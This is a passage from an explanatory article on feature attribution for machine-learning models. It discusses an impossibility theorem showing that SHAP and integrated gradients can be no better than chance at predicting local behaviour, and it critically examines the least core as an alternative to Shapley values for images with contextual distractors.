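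A feature can have the same attribution in two models even when increasing it slightly raises one model's output and lowers the other's. In a one-feature example, the feature is 1 and the baseline is 0. The first model returns the feature itself. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.5 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 as the feature reaches 1. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models.

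The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The baseline includes some values of the feature outside the small range in which the reader wants to predict the model's behaviour.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model has both. If a reader uses the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature, the worst-case chance of recognising a rising model and the worst-case chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1. Guessing by coin flip also gives a sum of 1.

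Worst cases may be rare among trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the simple functions axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution and the baseline meets a mild condition, the attribution differs in sign from the local slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on nearly every task. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On the three image datasets, every method was close to random, so those results give no reason to distrust Shapley values in particular. The image version of SHAP also removed pixels in blocks, while the test changed one pixel at a time.

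The theorem concerns features that can take many values, such as a pixel's brightness, and does not directly cover words that are either present or deleted. But "not bad film" shows that attributions can fail for words too. Deleting "bad" would lower the score from 2 to −1, even though its value of −0.5 suggests that the score would rise.

Attributions do reveal how linear models behave, and gradients correctly predict the effect of a small enough change to the input. One can also test the effect of a change directly by making it and calling the model. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output changes no faster than its input, and ask whether changing some pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect for a single pixel at least 92% of the time. For a watermark of ten pixels, a 90% chance of detection requires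 about 20,000 calls, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

The advice to define the task and then test it directly seems right. A Shapley value compares the input with versions of it that have parts removed, and the axioms don't connect that comparison to small changes.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns the choice between equally good models. It proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, a faithful ranking of the eyes must differ between the left-eye and right-eye classifiers, but a stable one must be the same for both. Treating the eyes as tied avoids the contradiction but leaves the ranking incomplete.

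### The least core

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, October 2026) proposes replacing the Shapley value itself for some images. It addresses *contextual distractors*, regions that lower a class's score when added to the rest of the complete image. Such a region may raise the score when little else is visible. Shapley values average over both situations, so the region can get positive credit even though it lowers the score of the complete image.

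Their alternative, the *least core*, is another idea from game theory. Write x(S) for the total credit of the players in S. The least core contains every division of the score that satisfies

$$x(N)=v(N),\qquad x(S)\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every coalition } S$$

with the smallest ε ≥ 0 for which such a division exists. No group of players gets much less than it would score alone.

Suppose a classifier scores a cat photograph that also contains a red marker, and the players are the marker and the two halves of the cat. The marker alone scores 3, each half alone scores 1, and either half with the marker scores 4. Both halves together score 9, but adding the marker lowers this to 6. The marker adds 3 when it joins first or second and subtracts 3 when it joins last, so its Shapley value is 1.

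The marker alone is worth 3 points and the two halves of the cat together are worth 9, but there are only 6 points to share. The least core makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, which here is 3 points for each side, so the cat gets all 6 points and the marker gets 0.

The general argument is short. If C is everything except the distractor D, then the least core guarantees C at least v(C) − ε. What is left for D is at most v(N) − v(C) + ε, its effect on the complete image plus ε. If D's average contribution never rises as more of the image becomes visible, its Shapley value exceeds its least-core credit by at least

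$$\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}(r_j-r_m)-\varepsilon$$

Here m is the number of players in C, and rⱼ is D's average contribution to coalitions of size j. In the cat example, this gives (6 + 6)/3 − 3 = 1, which equals the gap between the two methods. When ε is large, the bound can be negative, in which case it guarantees nothing.

The least core satisfies efficiency and gives a null player zero, but it can contain more than one division. In the cat example, one half could get 1 point and the other 5, although they are interchangeable, so symmetry can fail too. Nagarajan and colleagues' tests on natural photographs use the division with the smallest sum of squares, which is unique and gives interchangeable players equal values. This method can't also satisfy linearity, because by Shapley's theorem its result would then be the Shapley value.

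"Not bad film" shows the effect of losing linearity. Its least core contains every division of the 2 points that gives "film" 0, "not" between −1 and 6, and "bad" the rest. The Shapley values are in the middle of this range. The division with the smallest sum of squares gives "not" and "bad" 1 point each, so the explanation does not suggest that "bad" ever counts against the film.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also applies to the least core when v is a baseline or marginal value function measured from the empty input. The least core meets both of the theorem's conditions on the method. Its attributions have the required sum, and for a model that is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature its own contribution.

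Nagarajan and colleagues first trained networks to recognise dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on every dog and 30% of the cats. They then used photographs from Salient ImageNet, where people had labelled features that were not part of the main object. The table gives average attributions, per patch for the marker and per region for the photographs.

| Region | Network | Shapley | Least core |
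| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marker on cats | ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Marker on cats | Vision transformer | 0.419 | −0.221 |
| Natural distractors | ResNet-50 | 2.338 | 1.262 |
| Natural distractors | Vision transformer | 2.177 | 1.645 |
| Control regions | ResNet-50 | 0.614 | 0.838 |
| Control regions | Vision transformer | 1.810 | 1.959 |

In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a largely sufficient part of the image lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley values totalled 3.60, while the least core gave it 0.85.

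The least core gives distractors less credit, but on natural photographs the credit is still clearly positive. The way Nagarajan and colleagues selected regions also favours the result. They kept regions that raised the score in low-scoring contexts and lowered it in high-scoring ones. A region's contribution is the score with it minus the score without it, so a context that happens to score high without the region will tend to show a negative contribution even if the region is harmless.

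Computing the least core exactly takes one constraint per coalition, or 2⁶⁴ for the 64 patches in the marker test. The researchers instead sampled 6,400 coalitions, including each patch with probability 1/2. Almost all of these contain about half the image, so the sample almost certainly lacks the coalition the proof depends on, which contains everything except the marker. The experiments therefore show that the sampled method works as hoped, but they don't test the mechanism in the theorem.

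For the ResNet-50, averaging the marker's contribution over coalitions with about 65% of the other patches also gave the marker nearly the same credit as the least core did. Someone who only wants to know whether the fire lowers the stove's score in the complete photograph can remove the fire and run the model once more.
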